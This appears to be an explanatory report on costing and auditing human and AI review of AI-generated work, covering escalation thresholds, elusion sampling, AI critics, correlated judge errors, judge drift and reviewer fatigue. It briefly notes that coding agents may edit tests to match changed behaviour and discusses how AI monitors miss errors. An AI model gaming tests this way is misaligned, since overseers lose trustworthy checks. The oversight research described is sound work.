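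Sending a fixed number of items to people prevents the backlog, but in a week when the system makes twice as many errors, reviewers read no more than usual and the extra errors go out. It is safer to track how many items exceed the threshold, even when reviewers can't read them all, because a sudden rise is a warning that something has changed.

The threshold can become misleading when the inputs change. Suppose a miss costs $5,000, which puts the threshold at 0.57%. People should skip the outputs that the AI passed, since only 0.32% are bad. If the system starts handling harder requests and its base rate doubles from 2% to 4%, about 0.65% of the passed outputs will be bad, and people should read them all. The AI reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate haven't changed, and the number of flags rises only from 660 to 820.

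Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The chain still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though it judged slightly fewer pairs. A new kind of request could be a much bigger change than a new chatbot. Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes both the system and its AI reviewer stay fixed after calibration, so if a provider updates either model, the company needs fresh labels before it can rely on the old threshold.

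## Making each human check cheaper

The threshold for sending an item to a person depends on what the check costs, so a company with cheaper checks can afford to have people read more. In the running example, a check takes 12 minutes and costs $20. If the reviewer could do it in 4 minutes, it would cost $6.67, and reading the 9,340 outputs that the AI passed would cost about $62,300 instead of $186,800. If people still caught 21 of the 30 remaining errors, the cost per catch would fall from about $8,900 to about $3,000, which is also the new break-even cost of a miss.

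The lower price can reverse a decision. Suppose a miss costs $5,000:

| Who reads the outputs that the AI passed | Errors caught | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $154,300 |
| People, at 12 minutes each | 21 | $236,205 |
| People, at 4 minutes each | 21 | $111,672 |
| People, at 4 minutes each, with a catch rate of 50% | 15 | $141,642 |

The last row covers the case where the shorter check misses more. That check is still better than having nobody read the outputs, and each catch costs about $4,200. The catch rate would have to fall to about 23% before a catch cost $8,900 again. But if the faster check catches only 50%, a company that loses more than about $20,800 from each miss should keep the 12-minute check, because the six extra catches save more than they cost.

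Researchers have more often measured whether a method makes reviewers more accurate than how much time it saves. Accuracy also affects cost, because a reviewer who catches more errors in the same time costs less per error caught.

### Checking the plan or the tests

A plan may fit on one page when the code written from it runs to thousands of lines. A person can check that the plan describes the right thing and leave software to check that the code matches the plan. Fahn and Li, in an essay on AI-written work in organisations, recommend moving checks towards specifications, constraints, tests and interfaces (the agreed ways parts of a system connect).

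Osmani describes an engineer, Kun Chen, who works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and has largely stopped reviewing the code. An automated gate checks the code before it is merged, and he steps in when an agent gets stuck. Reading 40 pull requests at 12 minutes each would take him eight hours a day. This is one person's practice rather than a controlled test, and Osmani warns against copying it in a team with many users and an old codebase.

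Reviewers need tests to find where the output departs from the plan, because reading the plan won't reveal this. An agent can change what the program does and then edit the test to match, which is why Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code.

Missing requirements are harder to spot. Suppose a plan for a refund tool lets customers claim within 30 days but doesn't mention orders that the company has already refunded. The agent builds what the plan describes, every test passes, and some customers get refunded twice. A person who reads the plan should therefore spend much of the time looking for what it leaves out. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that users do engage with plans.

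### Asking for evidence with the output

Reviewers can spend much of their time finding out what a change was meant to do, whether anyone ran it, or where a figure came from. The system that produced the output usually had this information. Osmani points out that agents reason about their choices as they work, but their software usually discards the reasoning once the code is finished, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it.

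He would refuse to review a code change that arrived without a stated purpose, the test output and proof that somebody had run the code. He also suggests a short log of what the agent tried to do and which options it ruled out. For a report, the equivalent would be the quoted passage supporting each important claim. If the reviewer spends 8 of the 12 minutes in the running example gathering such material, attaching it cuts the check to 4 minutes.

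But the evidence may be false. Fahn and Li note that Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report with apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that don't exist. The long list of references had made the report look better supported than it was. Software can cheaply confirm that a cited paper exists and contains the quoted sentence. Test results are more reliable if the company's own system runs the tests and attaches the output, because an agent's claim that all tests passed also needs checking.

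Genuine evidence can still mislead if an agent quotes the one study that supports a claim and leaves out three that contradict it. A full record of the agent's steps would reveal the omission, but a reviewer can't read several hundred steps in four minutes. It is more practical to list failed steps and actions with outside effects first, and keep the rest for reviewers who want to look further.

### Smaller items and grouped approvals

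Agents tend to produce large changes. In data Osmani cites from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, pull requests by agents were 51% larger on average. Osmani finds that reviewers either reject a very large change or approve it without really reading it. A team can instruct its agents to make small changes and use software to return oversized ones before a person opens them.

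Size also helps predict which changes will take the most time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort* (2026), which Osmani cites, examined 33,707 pull requests by agents. About 28% merged almost instantly, but agents often abandoned the others once reviewers gave subjective feedback. Software could identify the demanding ones from simple signals such as file types and the size of the change. A team could use such a prediction to avoid spending an hour reviewing a change that the agent will never finish.

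Cutting a change into pieces can hide how the pieces interact. One pull request might remove a permission check from a page that only staff can reach, and another might open that page to the public. Each looks harmless on its own. It is safer to divide work by purpose than by a fixed number of lines, and to tell the reviewer which other changes belong to the same job.

Small approvals that share a purpose often take less time to review together. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to understand the project each time a request arrives, and one minute to judge each proposed command. Ten commands take 40 minutes if they arrive separately and 13 if they arrive in one request.

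But approving commands as a group also makes each click riskier. If each command has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, a group of ten has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer needs a way to reject one command without rejecting the other nine, or they may approve the whole group to avoid holding up the work. Commands that can't be undone should stay out of the group, because just one can do lasting harm.

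### Splitting an output into claims

A reviewer can check a report one claim at a time, even when the report can't be delivered in small pieces. The sentence "Revenue rose 12% to $40 million because of exports" contains three claims. Software can compare the growth rate and the total with the accounts, which leaves the reviewer to judge whether exports were the cause. The time saved depends on how many claims software can settle.

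The list of claims may be incomplete, and a report can be wrong even if every claim in it is right. If it compares one division's revenue with another's profit, both figures may match the accounts, but the comparison is meaningless. Someone still has to read the whole argument, though they can do it faster once the figures have been checked.

Splitting can also fail if the AI answers the parts before the person sees them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged questions on subjects such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by agents. In one arrangement, Google's Gemini divided a question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, so that human effort would go to the uncertain parts. On a set of questions about different cultures, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the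 parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Groups of three people answered 64.5% of all questions correctly with this help, compared with 62.5% without it. Their accuracy rose on the questions that Gemini got right by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions it got wrong. The study compared different sets of ratings and did not establish that the help caused the change, but the fall is large enough to be a reason to leave the answers blank.

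### AI critiques for human reviewers

An AI reviewer can also mark suspected faults so that the person knows where to look. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code produced by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code and describe each one. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques, many of them about these planted bugs.

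The researchers compared critiques by CriticGPT, by contractors alone, and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python, and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. On bugs that had arisen naturally, the three compared as follows:

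| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious bugs | False faults and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers preferred critiques by contractors working with a model to those by unassisted people more than 60% of the time. The contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they worked much like people who clear an AI's flags. The model's help made the critiques more thorough rather than quicker to write.

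McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training examples that one person had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the example again with the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of those cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second person substantially lowered the rating in 6% of cases. The examples in the two tests were selected differently, and some of the lower ratings could be mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that invented faults sometimes mislead trainers.

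The critiques didn't help measurably on hard problems from programming competitions. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct solution and a wrong one, and couldn't run the code. The model had needed many attempts to produce correct solutions, and a single critique usually couldn't find what was wrong with the failed ones. CriticGPT's main tests also used short pieces of code, with faults that a critique could point to in one place. Today's agents change many files at once, so the CriticGPT results are better evidence that critiques can help reviewers than of how much they would help a reviewer now.

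### Evidence or a verdict

An AI's critique can contain the evidence for a fault, its reasoning and its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which of these to show people. The AI fact-checker in the study split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were 87.7% accurate. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of several people.

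The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's work. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences depended on whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

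Only the search results with selected quotes helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. People can simply agree with a verdict, and the reasoning makes agreeing feel justified. If they see only quotes, they still have to decide what the quotes show. The quotes can also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues found no clear harm from showing a verdict alone, but showing it with either a confidence score or the evidence and reasoning caused over-reliance.

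The best arrangement let the AI handle the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 280 to people, along with the quotes. Its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Some of that two-point gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted individuals on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotes no longer helped. Showing people everything, with the confidence score, now made them less accurate. A company should therefore test such help again once its reviewers have some experience.

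The check was also labor-intensive. In the round that produced the 91.3%, each rating took about four minutes, and the method used several ratings per sentence.

Shi and colleagues tried to avoid steering people by showing three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, the groups' accuracy still fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right answer on questions about detecting lies, and 16% did on questions about emotional conversations.

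Accuracy also fell on dangerous plans by agents. The groups judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2% with the three suggestions and 84.9% with the question divided into parts. Unlike the DeepMind fact-checker, neither kind of help gave people search results. Both raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, so AI answers can sometimes be worth showing. A team would need to test them on its own outputs, and measure how often people correct the AI's mistakes separately from overall accuracy.

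### AI code review in daily use

OpenAI's current code reviewer can search the whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms this way than when it saw only the changed lines. When it comments on a pull request inside the company, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. It comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change.

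Their rule for when to post a comment weighs its benefit against the human time it uses:

$$\text{value of a comment} = P \times S - V - (1 - P) \times F$$

$P$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of the time a person needs to verify it, and $F$ is the further damage from a false alarm. Suppose verification costs $8, or about five minutes of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another $12 of damage. A comment about a $500 bug is then worth posting if it has at least a 4% chance of being correct. For a $20 bug, the chance has to be at least about 63%. A comment about a $5 style issue isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be correct.

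The cost $F$ includes lost trust, which makes developers less likely to read later comments. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of bugs but raises so many false alarms that developers read only half its comments. Developers then see 40% of the bugs. If another reviewer finds 60% and developers read 90% of its comments, they see 54%. This supports OpenAI's choice to prioritize reducing false alarms. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes the same choice at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where about 48% of users were still using the AI reviewer after eight weeks. The team could not sustain the labelling needed to measure the reviewer's accuracy by hand, so it also tracked how often developers accepted its suggestions.

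Acceptance varies widely between deployments:

| Comments | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, inside the company | Author changed the code | 52.7% |
| AI tools in public GitHub projects | Valid comment led to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| People in public GitHub projects | Valid comment led to a code change | 60% |
| AI reviewer at a company with 238 users | Comment labelled as resolved | 73.8% |

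The GitHub figures come from *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), and the last row from *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024). The shares aren't directly comparable. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit or closing a discussion doesn't prove that anyone fixed the fault. A developer may also change harmless code just to satisfy the reviewer. On GitHub, the least experienced developers acted on AI comments five times as often as the most experienced, perhaps because they had more to learn or were less able to recognise a bad suggestion.

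In the same GitHub study, developers were more likely to act on short comments that were mostly code, and ignored most comments about a pull request as a whole. A comment that points to specific lines and proposes a fix takes less time to judge.

Several AI reviewers may find more faults than one, but they also give people more to read. Osmani cites an engineer who ran four tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. He takes this as a reason to use reviewers that differ from each other. It could also mean that many of the flags were false alarms, which different tools are unlikely to share. The engineer would have to check the flags to find out, and that would use the human time that AI review was supposed to save.

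A review that finds no problems can also mislead. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat it as a guarantee, and Fahn and Li cite evidence that people check less carefully after an algorithm has checked first, a form of automation bias.

### Turning repeated findings into tests

If people keep finding the same fault, they can write a test for it and stop looking for it themselves. Suppose 10 of the 200 weekly errors in the running example are prices in the wrong currency. The AI reviewer misses 15% of errors, so on average 1.5 of the ten get through. If each miss costs $1,000, that is $1,500 a week. A test that catches all ten would take an engineer two hours to write, at a one-time cost of $200. Human reviewers would also have one less thing to remember.

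When a human reviewer's finding is too vague to turn into a test, a team can add it to the AI reviewer's instructions. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers reported adding the results of human reviews to the AI's instructions or background material, and 55% reported using instructions specific to a project or team. A model may apply such an instruction inconsistently, whereas a test gives the same result every time.

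However, tests can be too narrow. A test that looks for a dollar sign on a European invoice will miss a dollar amount written without a currency sign. Rules also accumulate, and some that are no longer needed start to flag good outputs. A measure of acceptance like ByteDance's can help, because a rule whose comments developers keep ignoring probably needs to be rewritten or deleted.

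## Measuring what the AI reviewer misses

A company that tracks how often developers accept an AI reviewer's comments learns whether the comments are useful, but learns nothing about the errors the reviewer missed. Suppose people in the running example read all 660 flagged outputs without making mistakes. They find 170 errors and 490 false alarms, so they know that about a quarter of the flags are right. They would get the same figures even if the week's outputs had contained 2,000 errors and the reviewer had missed 1,830 of them.

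In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of bias inside language models, software labelled the models' responses as unfair, fair or unclassifiable, and people judged 120 of them without seeing the labels. They agreed with 83 of the 86 "unfair" labels, so checking only those would have suggested that the software was right 97% of the time. That check would have missed 8 other responses that people judged to be unfair: 4 of the 23 labelled "fair" and 4 of the 11 that the software couldn't classify.

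### Sampling the outputs that passed

A company can estimate the misses from an audit sample, drawn at random from the outputs that passed. Lawyers call this an elusion test. When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, they sample the pile it set aside as irrelevant and count the relevant documents that eluded it. The estimate is

$$\text{estimated misses} = \frac{\text{errors found in the sample}}{\text{sample size}} \times \text{outputs passed}$$

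To avoid automation bias, the checkers shouldn't see the AI's verdict. But if the audit contains only passed outputs, they will soon work out the verdict. Adding 60 flagged outputs to a sample of 300 passed ones would cost another $1,200 and give the checkers about 15 more errors to find. Only the passed outputs count towards the estimate of misses.

In the running example, the AI passes 9,340 outputs, 30 of them bad. A sample of 300 costs $6,000 and contains about one error on average. Even if the checkers are perfect, they will find none 38% of the time. To see what a clean sample proves, the company can look for the highest error rate $p$ that would still produce one 5% of the time:

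$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad p \approx 1\%$$

So it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, or 93 outputs. If there were 93, the AI reviewer would have caught only 170 of 263 errors, a catch rate of 65%. (A quick way to get the limit is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

| Sample size | Cost | Chance of finding no errors | Errors that could remain after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
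| 100 | $2,000 | 72% | 276 |
| 300 | $6,000 | 38% | 93 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 3% | 28 |

Even if the week's sample of 300 contains one error, the estimate of 31 misses is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to about 170. The company would get a more precise estimate by combining several weeks of samples. At that rate, ten samples of 300 would contain about ten errors, enough to place the weekly number of misses between roughly 15 and 57, provided that neither the system nor the AI reviewer changed during those weeks.

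A single week's sample can still reveal a large change. Suppose the AI reviewer's catch rate falls from 85% to 50%. It now flags 590 outputs instead of 660, which looks like an improvement, but it misses 100 errors instead of 30. A sample of 300 would contain three or more errors in about 62% of such weeks, compared with 7% of normal weeks. At $1,000 per missed error, the audit costs far more than it saves by catching the usual one error. The company runs it to detect a decline that would otherwise cost about $70,000 a week.

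### Sampling more where risk is higher

A risk score can make the same number of checks more informative. In the earlier example, the 300 riskiest outputs that the AI passed contained 15 of the 30 errors, and the other 9,040 contained the rest. The company can sample the two groups at different rates, estimate the errors in each and add the results. The last column below shows the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure of 30:

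| How the company divides 300 checks | Errors in the sample, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all 9,340 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 45 from the riskiest 300, 255 from the rest | 2.7 | 24 |
| 150 from each group | 7.7 | 30 |

The division in the middle row is close to the best. Its estimate is as precise as one from a plain random sample of about 450, so it saves about $3,000. Taking half the sample from the risky group finds many more errors but doesn't improve the estimate, because it leaves too few checks for the group where errors are hardest to find. The escalation rule already has people read the risky outputs, which is the right way to stop errors, but a company that wants to know how many remain has to use most of its checks on outputs that look fine.

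The results also need weighting. If people check 45 of 300 risky outputs and 255 of the other 9,040, each error they find represents about 7 errors in the risky group and about 35 in the other. If they found two errors in the risky group and one in the other, the estimated total would be about 49. Treating all three as if they came from a plain random sample would give 93.

### Labels for the audit

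These calculations assume that the checkers never miss an error. If they catch only 70%, as the example's human reviewers do, they will find no errors in a sample of 300 about half the time, and as many as 133 errors could remain when that happens. The company can estimate the checkers' catch rate by planting known errors, then correct for it. It can also give the checkers more than 12 minutes per output, since they read only a few hundred.

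Auditors should record whether they would release each output, because that is the decision being tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends pass-or-fail labels for such decisions because they give the AI's catch rate and false alarm rate directly. It also advises keeping each expert's label instead of merging them into a single "truth", because five experts can share an interpretation that other qualified people would reject.

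If a model also labels the audit sample, the audit measures how well the AI reviewer agrees with that model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports how well an AI judge agreed with the reference labels for 54 coding cases, but a model calibrated against human experts had supplied 39 of those labels. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore largely compare one model with another.

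### Correcting AI labels with human ones

AI labels can still reduce the number of human labels an audit needs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapt a method from survey sampling that uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. To estimate the share of outputs that are bad, they use

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

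Here $f$ is the AI's label and $Y$ is the human label, with 1 for bad and 0 for good. $N$ outputs have only an AI label, and $n$ have both labels. The first term is the share that the AI labels bad, and the second is how much the AI overstates that share on the $n$ outputs that people also labeled.

Suppose an AI judge calls 12% of 10,000 customer-service answers unhelpful. People label 200 more answers from the same stream. The judge calls 26 of those unhelpful (13%) and people call 20 unhelpful (10%), so the judge overstates the share by 3 points. The corrected estimate is

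$$12\% - (13\% - 10\%) = 9\%$$

The human labels alone would have given 10%. The corrected figure is lower because the AI labels suggest that the 200 answers were slightly worse than usual. If the judge and the people disagreed on 10 of the 200, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the AI labels would take about 350 human labels.

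The method is valid however inaccurate the AI is, provided the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the same stream and nobody has used them to adjust the AI. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* describes an earlier check that broke the second condition. The researchers had adjusted their labelling software on the same responses they used to measure it, and they described the resulting agreement as optimistic in their notes.

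An inaccurate AI can also make the estimate less precise. In the running example, the AI reviewer wrongly flags 490 good outputs, while only 200 outputs are bad. If the company used the formula to estimate the base rate, the margin of error would be about 60% wider than with human labels alone. A later version avoids this by giving the AI labels less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, about a quarter, the company would need 239 human labels instead of 300, or 20% fewer.

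Even that saving applies only to a sample of all 10,000 outputs. Among the 9,340 that passed, the AI reviewer's verdict is always "pass", so it can't help distinguish the 30 bad ones from the rest. An audit of passed outputs would need the reviewer's risk score or labels from a different model.

### A limit on how many labels AI can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, its labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Adding more AI labels doesn't raise this limit. The greatest possible saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones:

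$$\frac{\text{human labels needed without the judge}}{\text{human labels needed with it}} \leq \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

When the judge is no more accurate than the model, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the ratio is at most 2. The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that people label a uniform random sample, that the estimate is correct on average, and that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time.

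The running example meets these conditions. The AI reviewer is less accurate than the system. It is right on 94.8% of outputs, with 490 false alarms and 30 misses, while the system is right on 98%, with 200 errors. Here $\rho^2$ is only about 0.2, so the saving is 20% rather than half.

Dorner and colleagues also tested judges on two public benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot answers. The possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often well below that. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the limit still held for judges weaker than the model under test.

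A better judge can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it reviews, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This is realistic when checking an output is much easier than producing it, as it can be with code. Sampling by risk group can also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that adding AI labels to such sampling rarely saved more than a factor of two over using human labels alone.

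Their results are also a reason not to judge an AI reviewer by how often it agrees with people. In the running example, a reviewer that passed every output would catch no errors, yet it would agree with the truth 98% of the time, more often than the actual reviewer does.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate into the estimate. In the simplest version, if the company knows that the AI flags 6.6% of outputs, catches 85% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, it can calculate that 2% of outputs are bad. This estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were really 4%, the same share of flagged outputs would mean that 3.2% were bad, and if it were 6%, only 0.8%. A company with few errors would therefore need to measure the AI's false alarm rate very accurately before relying on this method.

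### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

So far, the running example has assumed independent errors, with people catching 70% of what the AI missed. Anthropic's comparison of testers with its AI reviewer suggests this is too optimistic. If people catch only 40% of what the AI missed, the fifth design (the system redoes flagged work and people check the rest) misses 18 errors instead of 9.

That can change which design is best. At $10,000 a miss, the fifth design costs $371,160 instead of $281,205, which is more than the $304,300 cost of redoing the flags without human checks. The human checks save money only if a miss costs more than about $15,600, rather than $8,900.

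The audit also overstates the AI reviewer's catch rate when auditors miss the same errors as the AI. If the AI misses 30 of 200 errors and auditors catch 40% of those misses, they would report 12 on average, and the AI's catch rate would appear to be 93% instead of 85%.

Two AI models can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

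Comparing models fairly requires an adjustment for accuracy, because two good models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. An established measure of the overlap beyond chance is

$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, $k$ would be 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. *Correlated Errors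 in Large Language Models* also found that larger, more accurate models have highly correlated errors, even when their designs and providers differ.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. The evidence is correlational and limited to questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show how much two reviewers would overlap when they read a long report or a code change.

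*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) gives a more recent example from the review of agents' actions. Three leading models, developed independently, rated the severity of attacks on agents. Each gave exactly the right rating more than 85% of the time, and they agreed closely with each other. But in the most severe category they faced, all three rated every attack two levels too low. Their ratings reflected the worst single action, such as sending data outside, but not that a later step had made it worse. Comparing the three models with one another would not have revealed this error.

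A second AI reviewer can still be worth buying. Suppose one reads the 9,340 passed outputs at ten cents each, wrongly flags 5% of the good ones and catches 40% of the 30 errors that the first reviewer missed. It stops 12 errors for about $3,300 including redos, which is less than $280 per error. If each missed error costs $1,000, the second reviewer pays for itself by catching four. A company can use a second reviewer that misses many of the same errors as the first, but it shouldn't treat agreement between the two as evidence that few errors remain.

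### Telling a changed system from a changed judge

An audit measures the AI reviewer as it was when the sample was taken. After that, the provider may update the model, and the company's staff may edit the reviewer's instructions. When the number of flags changes, it can be hard to tell whether the system or the reviewer has changed. In the running example, weekly flags rise from 660 to 820 when the system's errors double. The same rise could occur if the system stayed the same and the reviewer's false alarm rate went from 5% to about 6.6%.

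*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the system by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people have already labelled. The current judge regularly re-scores outputs from this set. A change in the system affects only new outputs, so if the judge's scores on the anchors move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

Software has to look for such movement constantly, which creates a statistical problem. An ordinary significance test with a 5% false alarm rate is designed to run once. When Li repeated one after every re-scored anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's own method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. To bet that it has become harsher, the software starts with a stake of 1 and, after each re-scored anchor, multiplies it by

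$$1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$$

where $g$ measures the gap between the judge's score and the human label, $q_0$ is the average gap at the start, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The software can therefore check after every item without adding false alarms. This method raised a false alarm in 3% of the unchanged streams.

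A second set of bets tests for a fall in the quality of new outputs. If the anchors trigger an alarm before these bets do, or within a set number of items afterwards, Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the system.

Li tested the rule on chatbot answers and on summaries, using streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new items, the rule detected a switch to a more lenient Gemini model in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs.

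Changes in the judge were harder to identify when it was given stricter instructions, because lower scores can look like a worse system. When the anchors had up to 300 extra items to raise an alarm, the rule correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the system. When both change, the rule flags only the judge, so the company has to recalibrate the judge and then check the system again.

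The full arrangement uses a cheap judge on every item and a strong judge on 30% of new items, plus the anchors. It costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A cheaper version costs 21% as much but misses most declines in the system. At Li's prices, having the strong judge score 10,000 items costs $15.60, so the full arrangement saves less than $6. At the running example's ten cents a check, it would save $360. The human labels cost much more. At $20 each, 200 anchors come to $4,000, though the company can reuse them until its standards change.

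A company with few errors should choose its anchors deliberately, for example by taking 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones from past audits and complaints. In the running example, 200 random outputs would include only about four bad ones. If the reviewer used to catch 85 of the 100 bad outputs and now catches 70, something has probably changed. But 85% isn't a reliable estimate of the reviewer's catch rate on new outputs, because the bad outputs in the set are all ones that somebody noticed.

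Li's work is a single-author preprint that tests the method on recorded data rather than a live product. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately could. Li's design also pools the anchors across topics, so it would be harder to detect a judge that became worse only at reviewing code, for example. A company that depends on code review would need a separate set of code anchors.

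## Keeping human reviewers attentive

A person's catch rate can change as much as an AI reviewer's, and is most likely to change when the amount of AI output grows. But the running example assumes that people catch 70% of the bad outputs they read, no matter how many they have already read that day.

### One company's reviews as its output tripled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year using AI. He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull request volume grew 3.1 times over its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from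 about 19% to 84%.

Those percentages hide what happened to the amount of work. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the figures imply roughly the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many. It looks as if each person could read only a fixed amount carefully, and most of the extra changes were approved with a click or not reviewed at all. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But the typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so it's unlikely that the new ones simply needed less discussion.

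Any damage didn't show up in the company's records. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier work declined slightly, and developers weren't disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

The steady revert rate is much weaker evidence about slower damage. Reverts only count errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Because volume tripled, a steady rate also means about three times as many reverts. And because AI review expanded while human review shrank, the data can't show whether the AI caught what people stopped catching or whether human comments had rarely prevented reverts anyway.

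### Fatigue, deference and rare errors

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when someone has to approve many items that are nearly all harmless. For instance, the testers who approved Claude Code's commands stopped fewer dangerous ones late in a session than early on. The silent approvals at the software company may be due to approval fatigue, but they may also be due to a shortage of time. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who has twice the work to do in the same hours.

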